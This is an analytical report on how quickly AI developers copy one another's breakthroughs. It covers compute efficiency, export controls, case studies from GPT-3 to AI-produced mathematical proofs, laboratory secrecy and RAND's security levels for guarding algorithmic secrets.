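*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that switching from LSTM networks to transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 77 at the training scale of 2017 and by 352 at that of 2023. At the 2023 scale, dividing compute better between larger models and more training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else in the estimate multiplied it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. For a developer training at the very small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the same advances would have multiplied efficiency by only about 20.

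Copying many small techniques may also yield less than a follower expects. In the same experiments, multiplying the gains from each change alone predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced one of 7.9-fold.

The large figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the experiments used around 100,000 times less compute than the scale at which some of the gains apply. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave a total of 6,930, twice the current figure. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in how strongly performance responds to scale, and found them negligible. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change either, but their data begin five years after the transformer appeared. The evidence that transformers gain more from scale is fairly good, but the size of the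 effect at the frontier is uncertain.

If such advances are common, a follower with few chips has trouble recognising them, because they may look unimpressive in small experiments. GRASP had a similar problem among SAT solvers. A leader's success shows the follower that an advance works, but the follower still needs a large training run to get the full benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, models an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them.

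### Why are followers only months behind?

If compute matters so much, it may seem odd that open models trail closed ones by only about four to six months on Epoch AI's index. One explanation is that a ten-fold gap doesn't represent much time. The leaders' effective compute has grown so fast that they had a tenth of today's level less than a year ago. If leader and follower grow at the same rate and the follower copies every method at once, the lag in years is

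lag = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software, including better data, contributes a further factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Together these give 41-fold growth a year. At that rate, a ten-fold gap equals a lead of log(10) / log(41) = 0.62 years, or about seven months. The last column of the table assumes that distillation saves the follower a factor of three.

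| Yearly gain from software | Lag with a ten-fold gap | Lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 3 months |

The short measured lags are therefore compatible with a large role for compute. The calculation is rough because slow copying would lengthen the lag and some of the apparent software gain may come from larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. With software progress alone, at tenfold a year, the lag would be 12 months, or about six months with distillation.

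In the formula, the lag depends on the ratio between leaders' and followers' compute, so it can stay steady even while leaders spend far more each year. Ho tentatively guesses that this ratio hasn't changed much. Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

Chinese followers may also have had more chips than American export controls intended. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with another banned chip, the B300. Moonshot disputed the documents. At the usual eight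 chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, too few on their own to explain a leading model.

### Chip controls as a limit on copying

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe shortly before the rules changed, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It wanted more chips partly for Kimi K4, which *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described as much larger than K3.

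In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the American export controls, relaxed them for some chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 19 November, BIS tightened the controls by closing much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

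The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's H800s are about as fast at arithmetic, and 760 of them would take about five months to complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still repeat a 2024 training run, but it could not quickly train a much larger model. It might spread the training across several data centres, though the rule adds up the capacity of sites that work together as one.

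Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a year between releases, the average age of Moonshot's latest major model would rise from three months to six. That would add three months to the company's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The lag of Chinese models as a group might grow by less, because other companies release models in between.

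Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that better defences against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, at least until richer rivals adopt the same methods.

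Scarce chips also limit how many people a follower can serve. DeepSeek reportedly cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying users in November (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Followers also have less money. Epoch AI reported in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they would struggle to match the leaders' spending even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

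## Which AI breakthroughs were copied slowly or not at all?

Rivals nearly matched most of the best-known AI breakthroughs since 2019 within about a year. The clearest exceptions are two game-playing programs, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which nobody has publicly reproduced at full strength. Outsiders sometimes waited much longer for access to a comparable system, because the first group to catch up kept its own private.

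### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 gave the network's design, its size (175 billion parameters) and the main training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the prepared training text. DeepMind had a better model within seven months but did not release it either. Researchers could not download a model of this size until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. BLOOM followed two months later.

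Both copies of GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, fell short of it on some tests. OPT-175B came within two percent of GPT-3 in the comparison that Rethink Priorities used. Stanford researchers later ran a broader evaluation that included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3 answered 42% of these correctly, OPT-175B 32% and BLOOM 30%. Guessing gives 25%, so OPT-175B had less than half of GPT-3's advantage over guessing. BLOOM was built by about a thousand researchers using a French public supercomputer. Their aim was also different, as they trained it on 46 human languages, so less of its training was in English.

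Meta's final training run began in November 2021, almost a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, and took about two of the 23 months. The run used 992 GPUs, and Meta's published logbook describes constant trouble. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. A paper about a model's design is little help with such problems.

### GPT-4

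OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. Its March 2023 technical report gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Google announced Gemini Ultra, a model of about the same level, that December and released it in February 2024. Anthropic followed with Claude 3 Opus in March. Rivals with closed models took 11 to 12 months after GPT-4's release to release theirs, and the first open model to match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index took about 14 months.

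According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about 19 months after that training ended. Anthropic also had its model before release, so it was at most about 19 months behind.

OpenAI's models improved little while rivals were catching up to GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI built its next models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times GPT-3's. Few companies could afford that much in 2023, but Google could, and it said that May that it was already training Gemini. Google's delay in matching GPT-4 probably had more to do with the time needed to train and test such a large model than with OpenAI's silence.

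### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of the atoms from the sequence and from those of related proteins in other species. If two places in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs.

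DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, far above every other team's. For the next seven and a half months, outsiders had little more than a conference talk and a short summary to work from.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington used those ideas in its own program, RoseTTAFold, and described it in a preprint in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than anything before it. Epoch AI cites the fact that a small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2 within seven months as evidence that rivals can rebuild a breakthrough from limited public information.

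DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021, but the code could only make predictions. Without training code, researchers could not retrain the network for a new purpose or study how it learned. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and its partners wrote that code, trained the network from scratch to about the same accuracy and released the result as OpenFold in June 2022, 19 months after the CASP14 contest and 11 months after DeepMind's release. Few people had a reason to do this work, because most biologists only wanted predictions, which DeepMind already gave them for free.

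### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no code or weights. Scientists could use it only through a website that limited how many predictions they could make per day and which molecules they could test. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the system to develop drugs. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter objecting that others could not check or build on the work, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

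Competitors were faster. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. A standard test called PoseBusters measures how often a program places a small molecule within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position. Chai Discovery reported 77% for Chai-1, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. That difference is about four of the test's 428 structures, too few to show which program is better.

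DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November, but gave the weights only to academics who asked for them, for non-commercial use. Six days later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 with its weights and training code, and allowed commercial use. In their first report, Boltz-1 gave an acceptable prediction for 83% of the protein pairs in a small set from CASP, compared with 76% for Chai-1. ByteDance's Protenix, another reproduction with training code, had a full technical report by January 2025.

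Withholding the code therefore delayed competitors by a few months at most. They had a good description of the method, and the main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Drug companies also wanted a version they could use commercially, so someone was willing to pay for the work.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server with each of the game's three races. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game for two teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, though it could use only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

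Both companies published long papers on their methods, and DeepMind added pseudocode. Neither released the trained networks or the complete training system.

DeepMind trained a league of 12 AlphaStar agents against one another, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days, which comes to 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days. OpenAI trained its network for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. In total this is

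770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations

A follower could have used much less compute. OpenAI had kept changing the network's design during training and adapting it to new versions of the game, so it trained a second network from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the first network's compute, and the second network won more than 98% of its games against the first.

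Several Chinese teams tried to reproduce AlphaStar. Tencent built TStarBot-X with far less computing power, and the startup inspir.ai built SCC, which beat professional players at a live event in 2020. The open-source project DI-star later reported grandmaster-level play. But these teams mostly trained their programs to play one race against itself, a much smaller task than AlphaStar's. Nobody has published a Dota 2 program as strong as OpenAI Five, though Tencent beat professionals at Honor of Kings, a similar game that it owns.

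Cost was a serious obstacle to copying OpenAI Five in 2019, but it does not explain the lack of copies since. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, training that model took about 60 times as many operations as training OpenAI Five. A company that could train R1 could afford to build a Dota program, but it would gain little from one now that language models attract the customers.

### AlphaProof

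In July 2024 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a companion geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof, which solved three of the four, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It learns from its successes by a method related to AlphaZero's. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

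DeepMind described the system only in outline until November 2025, when *Nature* published the full paper, almost 16 months after the announcement. Rivals had caught up by then. At the July 2025 Olympiad, ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached the silver-medal level and Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, reached the gold-medal level, both with proofs in Lean. Models from OpenAI and DeepMind also reached gold-medal scores that month, with proofs in ordinary language.

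The lag was therefore about a year, but this figure is imprecise because the Olympiad, like the SAT Competition, is annual.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems. A published proof gives rivals the result but not the system that found it, so a fair test of whether another laboratory has caught up is whether its system can solve a different problem of similar difficulty.

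The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. A blowup is easier to construct if an outside force can push the fluid, though the force must stay smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on such problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 7 September they released proofs of forced blowup for three simpler fluid equations. Their method builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to the mathematician Tao (2026) in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous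 medium*. It adds finer and finer ripples that make the flow more extreme while the outside force stays well behaved. Tao thought the method had a good chance of extending to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI announced a proof of forced blowup for Navier–Stokes itself the next day. It had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had an answer 88 hours after launching the first agents. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI published a written proof and the Lean version with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), but did not release the model.

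### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI took up a line of research it had learned about from his work with Alpöge. The two had put all their drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions. By his account, OpenAI said the model had not looked up user data but did not answer the training question. It eventually acknowledged that it had sent its first prompt after news of their work had reached the company. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but refused to include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor.

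OpenAI denies accessing either mathematician's user data while working on the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that once OpenAI could see the others' work, the two approaches appeared to differ, and that the company had simply been curious whether its model could match what Anthropic's had reportedly done. OpenAI considered it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out.

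Both sides agree that rumours of success prompted OpenAI to start. A proof followed the rumour in less than five days, the fastest case of the "four minute mile" effect. It is hard to say who was following whom, because OpenAI reached Navier–Stokes first, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had the earlier breakthrough and had used both companies' models.

### The October and November results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. So a rival with an equally good model could produce many such results cheaply, even if the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions.

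The most important of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of ½. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros with a real part above some fixed number less than 1. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

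On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He had produced the proof with an internal Anthropic model. The same day, he and Buckmaster published an AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they published one for the related Euler equations. The table lists the main results of that autumn.

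| Date in 2026 | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Forced blowup for three simpler fluid equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Claude and Codex |
| 8 September | Forced blowup for Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's internal model |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's internal model |
| 20 November | Unforced blowup for Euler and Navier–Stokes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Coiculescu on Euler and heavy use of AI |
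| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation | Alpöge and an internal Anthropic model |

If OpenAI had a lead in September, Anthropic's side had results at least as hard within 73 days of the Navier–Stokes announcement and 45 days of the quasi-Riemann one. These numbers don't measure the models alone, because the two companies' models had different amounts of human help. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, guided the search for the Riemann proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), though he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. OpenAI's model mostly worked from a single prompt. The table includes only results from these two companies' systems or their users, so it doesn't show how far behind other developers are.

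The November fluid proofs weren't copies of OpenAI's either. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes strategy as one that experts had expected to work. The strategy is to find an approximate blowup numerically, then prove that an exact one exists close by. In September another group, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, had independently found a promising numerical candidate for the unforced Euler equations with little help from AI, but Tao noted that they still had no rigorous proof.

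Even a fully published proof can be hard to learn from. The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof's ideas are still mostly hidden in the code. By contrast, specialists worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks and found that it combined known ideas in a surprising way, so rivals can reuse those ideas.

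Mathematicians outside the laboratories cannot use either internal model. In September an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It warned of a "two-tier system" in which the laboratories advance faster than everyone else.

### Why some copies take so long

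The obstacles to copying are cost, private data, accumulated engineering, secrecy and lack of interest. Most cases involve more than one, but we can sometimes tell which matters most by looking at what happens when one disappears. If secrecy is the main obstacle, copies should appear soon after the originator publishes the method. Rivals matched AlphaProof before its full paper came out, and AlphaFold 3 before its code did, so secrecy was not holding them back much by then. If cost is the main obstacle, copies should appear as chips become cheaper and budgets grow, as happened with GPT-4.

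Leads based on private data and accumulated engineering last longer. Companies that sell optimisation solvers have both, and have stayed ahead of free programs for many years. Groups copying AlphaFold could get most of the data they needed from a public archive and much of the know-how from DeepMind's papers. Even with DeepMind's prediction code, OpenFold needed 11 months to rebuild the training process.

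A list of dates doesn't distinguish a durable lead from a lack of interest, because no copy appears in either case. An advance counts as a durable lead only if rivals tried to match it and failed. Suppose developers publish eight advances in a year. Rivals try to copy four of them, match three within a year and give up on the fourth. Nobody tries the other four. After five years, five of the eight remain unmatched, which suggests that most leads last a long time. But of the four that rivals tried to copy, only one remains unmatched. OpenAI Five belongs with the untried advances unless evidence of a serious attempt turns up. AlphaStar is less clear, since several teams tried but none is known to have spent as much as DeepMind.

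Failed attempts are hard to find. A company that abandons a copy has no reason to announce it, and researchers gain little from publishing a program that is weaker than the original. They are more likely to present it as a study of cheaper training or of a simpler version of the task, as the StarCraft teams did. Meta's logbook is unusual because it records failures, and Meta published it only after succeeding. Leaving out failed attempts makes copying look easier than it is. A company may also match a rival's advance internally and never tell anyone, which would make copying look harder than it is.

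## Does growing secrecy at AI laboratories lengthen their leads?

Leading American AI laboratories disclose much less about their methods than they did in 2020, but open models matched GPT-4 faster than they had matched GPT-3, and matched OpenAI's o1 even faster. Secrecy may still have slowed the followers, but their gains in money, chips and staff over the same years could have hidden the effect. The laboratories also keep some of their strongest models out of public comparisons, so their leads may be longer than those comparisons indicate.

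### What the laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI became more secretive over time, but not steadily. It withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released the weights nine months later. It withheld GPT-3's weights but described the training in more detail than before. For GPT-4, it withheld both the weights and the details of the training.

| Did OpenAI disclose it? | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
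|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Learning rate | No | Yes | No |
| Sources of the training text | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Weights | Yes, after nine months | No | No |

Companies now publish a system card or model card with most major models. They can be long, but they mainly cover test results and risks, so a rival learns what the model can do and little about how to build it. Some cards also come late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and that OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after the launch.

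OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start. Google and Anthropic at first showed their reasoning models' complete chains of thought, but in 2025 both began replacing at least the longer ones with summaries. Rivals therefore see less of how the models work and have less text to use for distillation.

Google DeepMind also restricted the publication of its research. The Financial Times reported this in spring 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules required several approvals and put a six-month embargo on certain papers, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer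 papers now, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini.

The six-month embargo is about as long as open models' entire lag on some measures. But DeepMind had already held back its Gopher paper for an estimated nine months in 2021, so the embargo may have partly formalised an existing practice.

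### Models that stay inside the company

A laboratory can also withhold the model itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Delaney and Acharya noted that major models spend months inside their companies before release, partly for safety testing. They expected companies to hold models back for longer as the models became useful for AI research, because selling access would give rivals the same tool. One of their examples was an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad months before its planned release.

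The delay before release has not grown steadily, however. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. He counts from November 2023, when the company already had a forerunner of o1 known as Q*. He judged in 2026 that competition was forcing companies to release models fairly soon after testing them. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its employees first had it, though only selected partners could use it.

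By November 2026 companies were again holding back much stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Both companies had used unreleased models to produce their mathematical results that autumn, which fits this account. The employees were mainly concerned about safety rather than protecting a lead, but withholding a model denies rivals access to it whatever the reason.

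### Open publication in China

Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish the weights of their leading models, and often their methods. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, but they were weaker than its best closed models.

China's government may limit this openness. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

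*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that China's draft rules would restrict the core technology of other large models if they reach 10²⁶ operations of compute, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so 荣 expects it to have no real effect on the open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it isn't exempt.

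Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and developer services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules for new open models are less clear. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would need a licence. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If a licence took three months, open models' measured lag could grow by three months even if Chinese developers worked as fast as before.

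### Why ideas are hard to guard

A company that stops publishing a method still has to prevent leaks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the think tank RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares this with guarding a model's weights. A company can keep the weights on a few secure servers, but a method exists in code, design documents, messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. A method can also be very short, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

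Some methods are easier to protect than others. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that can be explained in one sentence, and a secret is safer when five researchers know it than when hundreds of engineers do. Outsiders can also infer some methods from the product. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, but a training trick may leave no visible sign. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

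They identified 44 ways methods could leak, in nine categories that include hacking, bribery, physical access and compromised suppliers. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on stolen weights. The other six apply mainly because people can talk about an idea or see it on a screen. The experts worried most about leaks through people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation.

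Rivals can also learn a laboratory's secrets by hiring its researchers. Fortune (2026) described elite researchers moving between laboratories at "dizzying speed". TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind uses non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff from joining rivals, in some cases for a year on paid leave. A year is longer than most measured lags, so much of what these researchers know may be out of date when they can start work elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily copy this policy, because California, where both are based, generally does not enforce non-compete clauses.

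### What strict security would cost

RAND designed five security levels, each to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The table gives the rough limits of each attacker's resources and some of the measures each level would require.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Secure logins, encrypted disks |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
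| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal barriers between projects, no personal devices, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Isolated networks, separate encryption for each project, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a leading state's help | Separate shielded buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

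The first two levels barely disrupt research, and the third causes noticeable friction. RAND does not estimate how much the top two levels would slow research, but expects them to change how a laboratory operates.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who needs a result from another project. At level 4, two members of that project must approve her request. She then receives only a summary, marked so that investigators could trace a leaked copy to her. At level 5, she does not know who works on the other project. She applies through an administrator, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a fixed place. Chen might wait days for an answer that colleagues could otherwise give her over lunch.

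If secrecy rules slowed a laboratory's research by 20%, it would make only as much progress in a year as it used to make in 9.6 months. A rival that relied entirely on copying would slow down too, but one that did all its own research would gain 2.4 months on the laboratory each year. Against a rival that did some of each, the laboratory would lengthen its lead only if losing access to its ideas set the rival back by more than 2.4 months a year.

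RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest security measures are worth it. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded facilities essential against hostile states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were necessary or cost-effective. Supporters of strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive.

### How much the secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets could soon be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute, and that American laboratories were barely protecting them. He assumed that better algorithms save about half an order of magnitude of compute a year. If a laboratory keeps t years of such progress to itself, its advantage is

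10^(t/2)

Six months of secret progress would be worth a factor of 1.8, two years a factor of 10 and four years a factor of 100. His estimates therefore hold only if a laboratory keeps two to four years of progress secret and its rivals find nothing equivalent themselves.

Aschenbrenner's evidence was that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that researchers discussed them at parties. He thought better protection was possible, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the key details of a breakthrough. He noted that some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give away enough in an hour to destroy the firm's advantage.

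Shlegeris thinks AI companies have little "secret sauce". He points out that open models are not far behind closed ones, although the developers of open models have less compute and worse data. His median guess is that working at a leading AI company would give him private information as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers.

That figure is about information useful for AI safety, so it doesn't measure how far a company's methods are ahead. A trick that halved training costs could be worth billions of dollars to a rival but have almost no value for AI safety. Shlegeris also acknowledges that distillation may make open developers' methods look better than they are.

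Shlegeris mentions a few important secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide compute between larger models and more training text before DeepMind published the answer in 2022. OpenAI was also early to use reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and was initially quite secretive about it. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about it.

Short lags fit both positions. Rivals could be keeping up because there is little to steal, as Shlegeris believes, or because the secrets leak, as Aschenbrenner feared. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to pull years ahead only if they improved their security, so the lack of such a lead does not refute him. DeepSeek built a reasoning model without a description of OpenAI's method, which gives Shlegeris some support, but that is only one case. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's private advantage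 is too imprecise to show which of them is right.

### Have lags grown as disclosure fell?

If secrecy lengthened leads and nothing else changed, open models should have taken longer to match OpenAI's later models. The third column of the table shows how long they took, counted from the paper's publication for GPT-3 and from release for the other two models. The last column adds the time OpenAI held each result back.

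| Model | What OpenAI disclosed about the method | Months until an open model matched it | Months including the time held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Design, size, main training settings | 23 | About 27 |
| GPT-4 | Almost nothing | About 14 | About 21 |
| o1 | The general approach, without details | 4 to 9 | At most 14 to 19 |

The lag fell in both columns, but much less steeply in the last one. The last figure for o1 is a maximum because OpenAI's November 2023 version was probably weaker than the finished model. Closed rivals, by contrast, took longer to match GPT-4 than GPT-3, though GPT-4 also required far more compute.

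Secrecy may have slowed followers even though the lags fell, because other changes could have sped them up. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, investors put much more money into language models. Many organisations wanted a reasoning model by late 2024, whereas few had wanted their own GPT-3 in 2020. Followers also had better open models to start from and stronger closed ones to distil. If these changes shortened the lag by 13 months while secrecy lengthened it by four, the lag would fall from 23 months to 14, and secrecy would seem to have had no effect.

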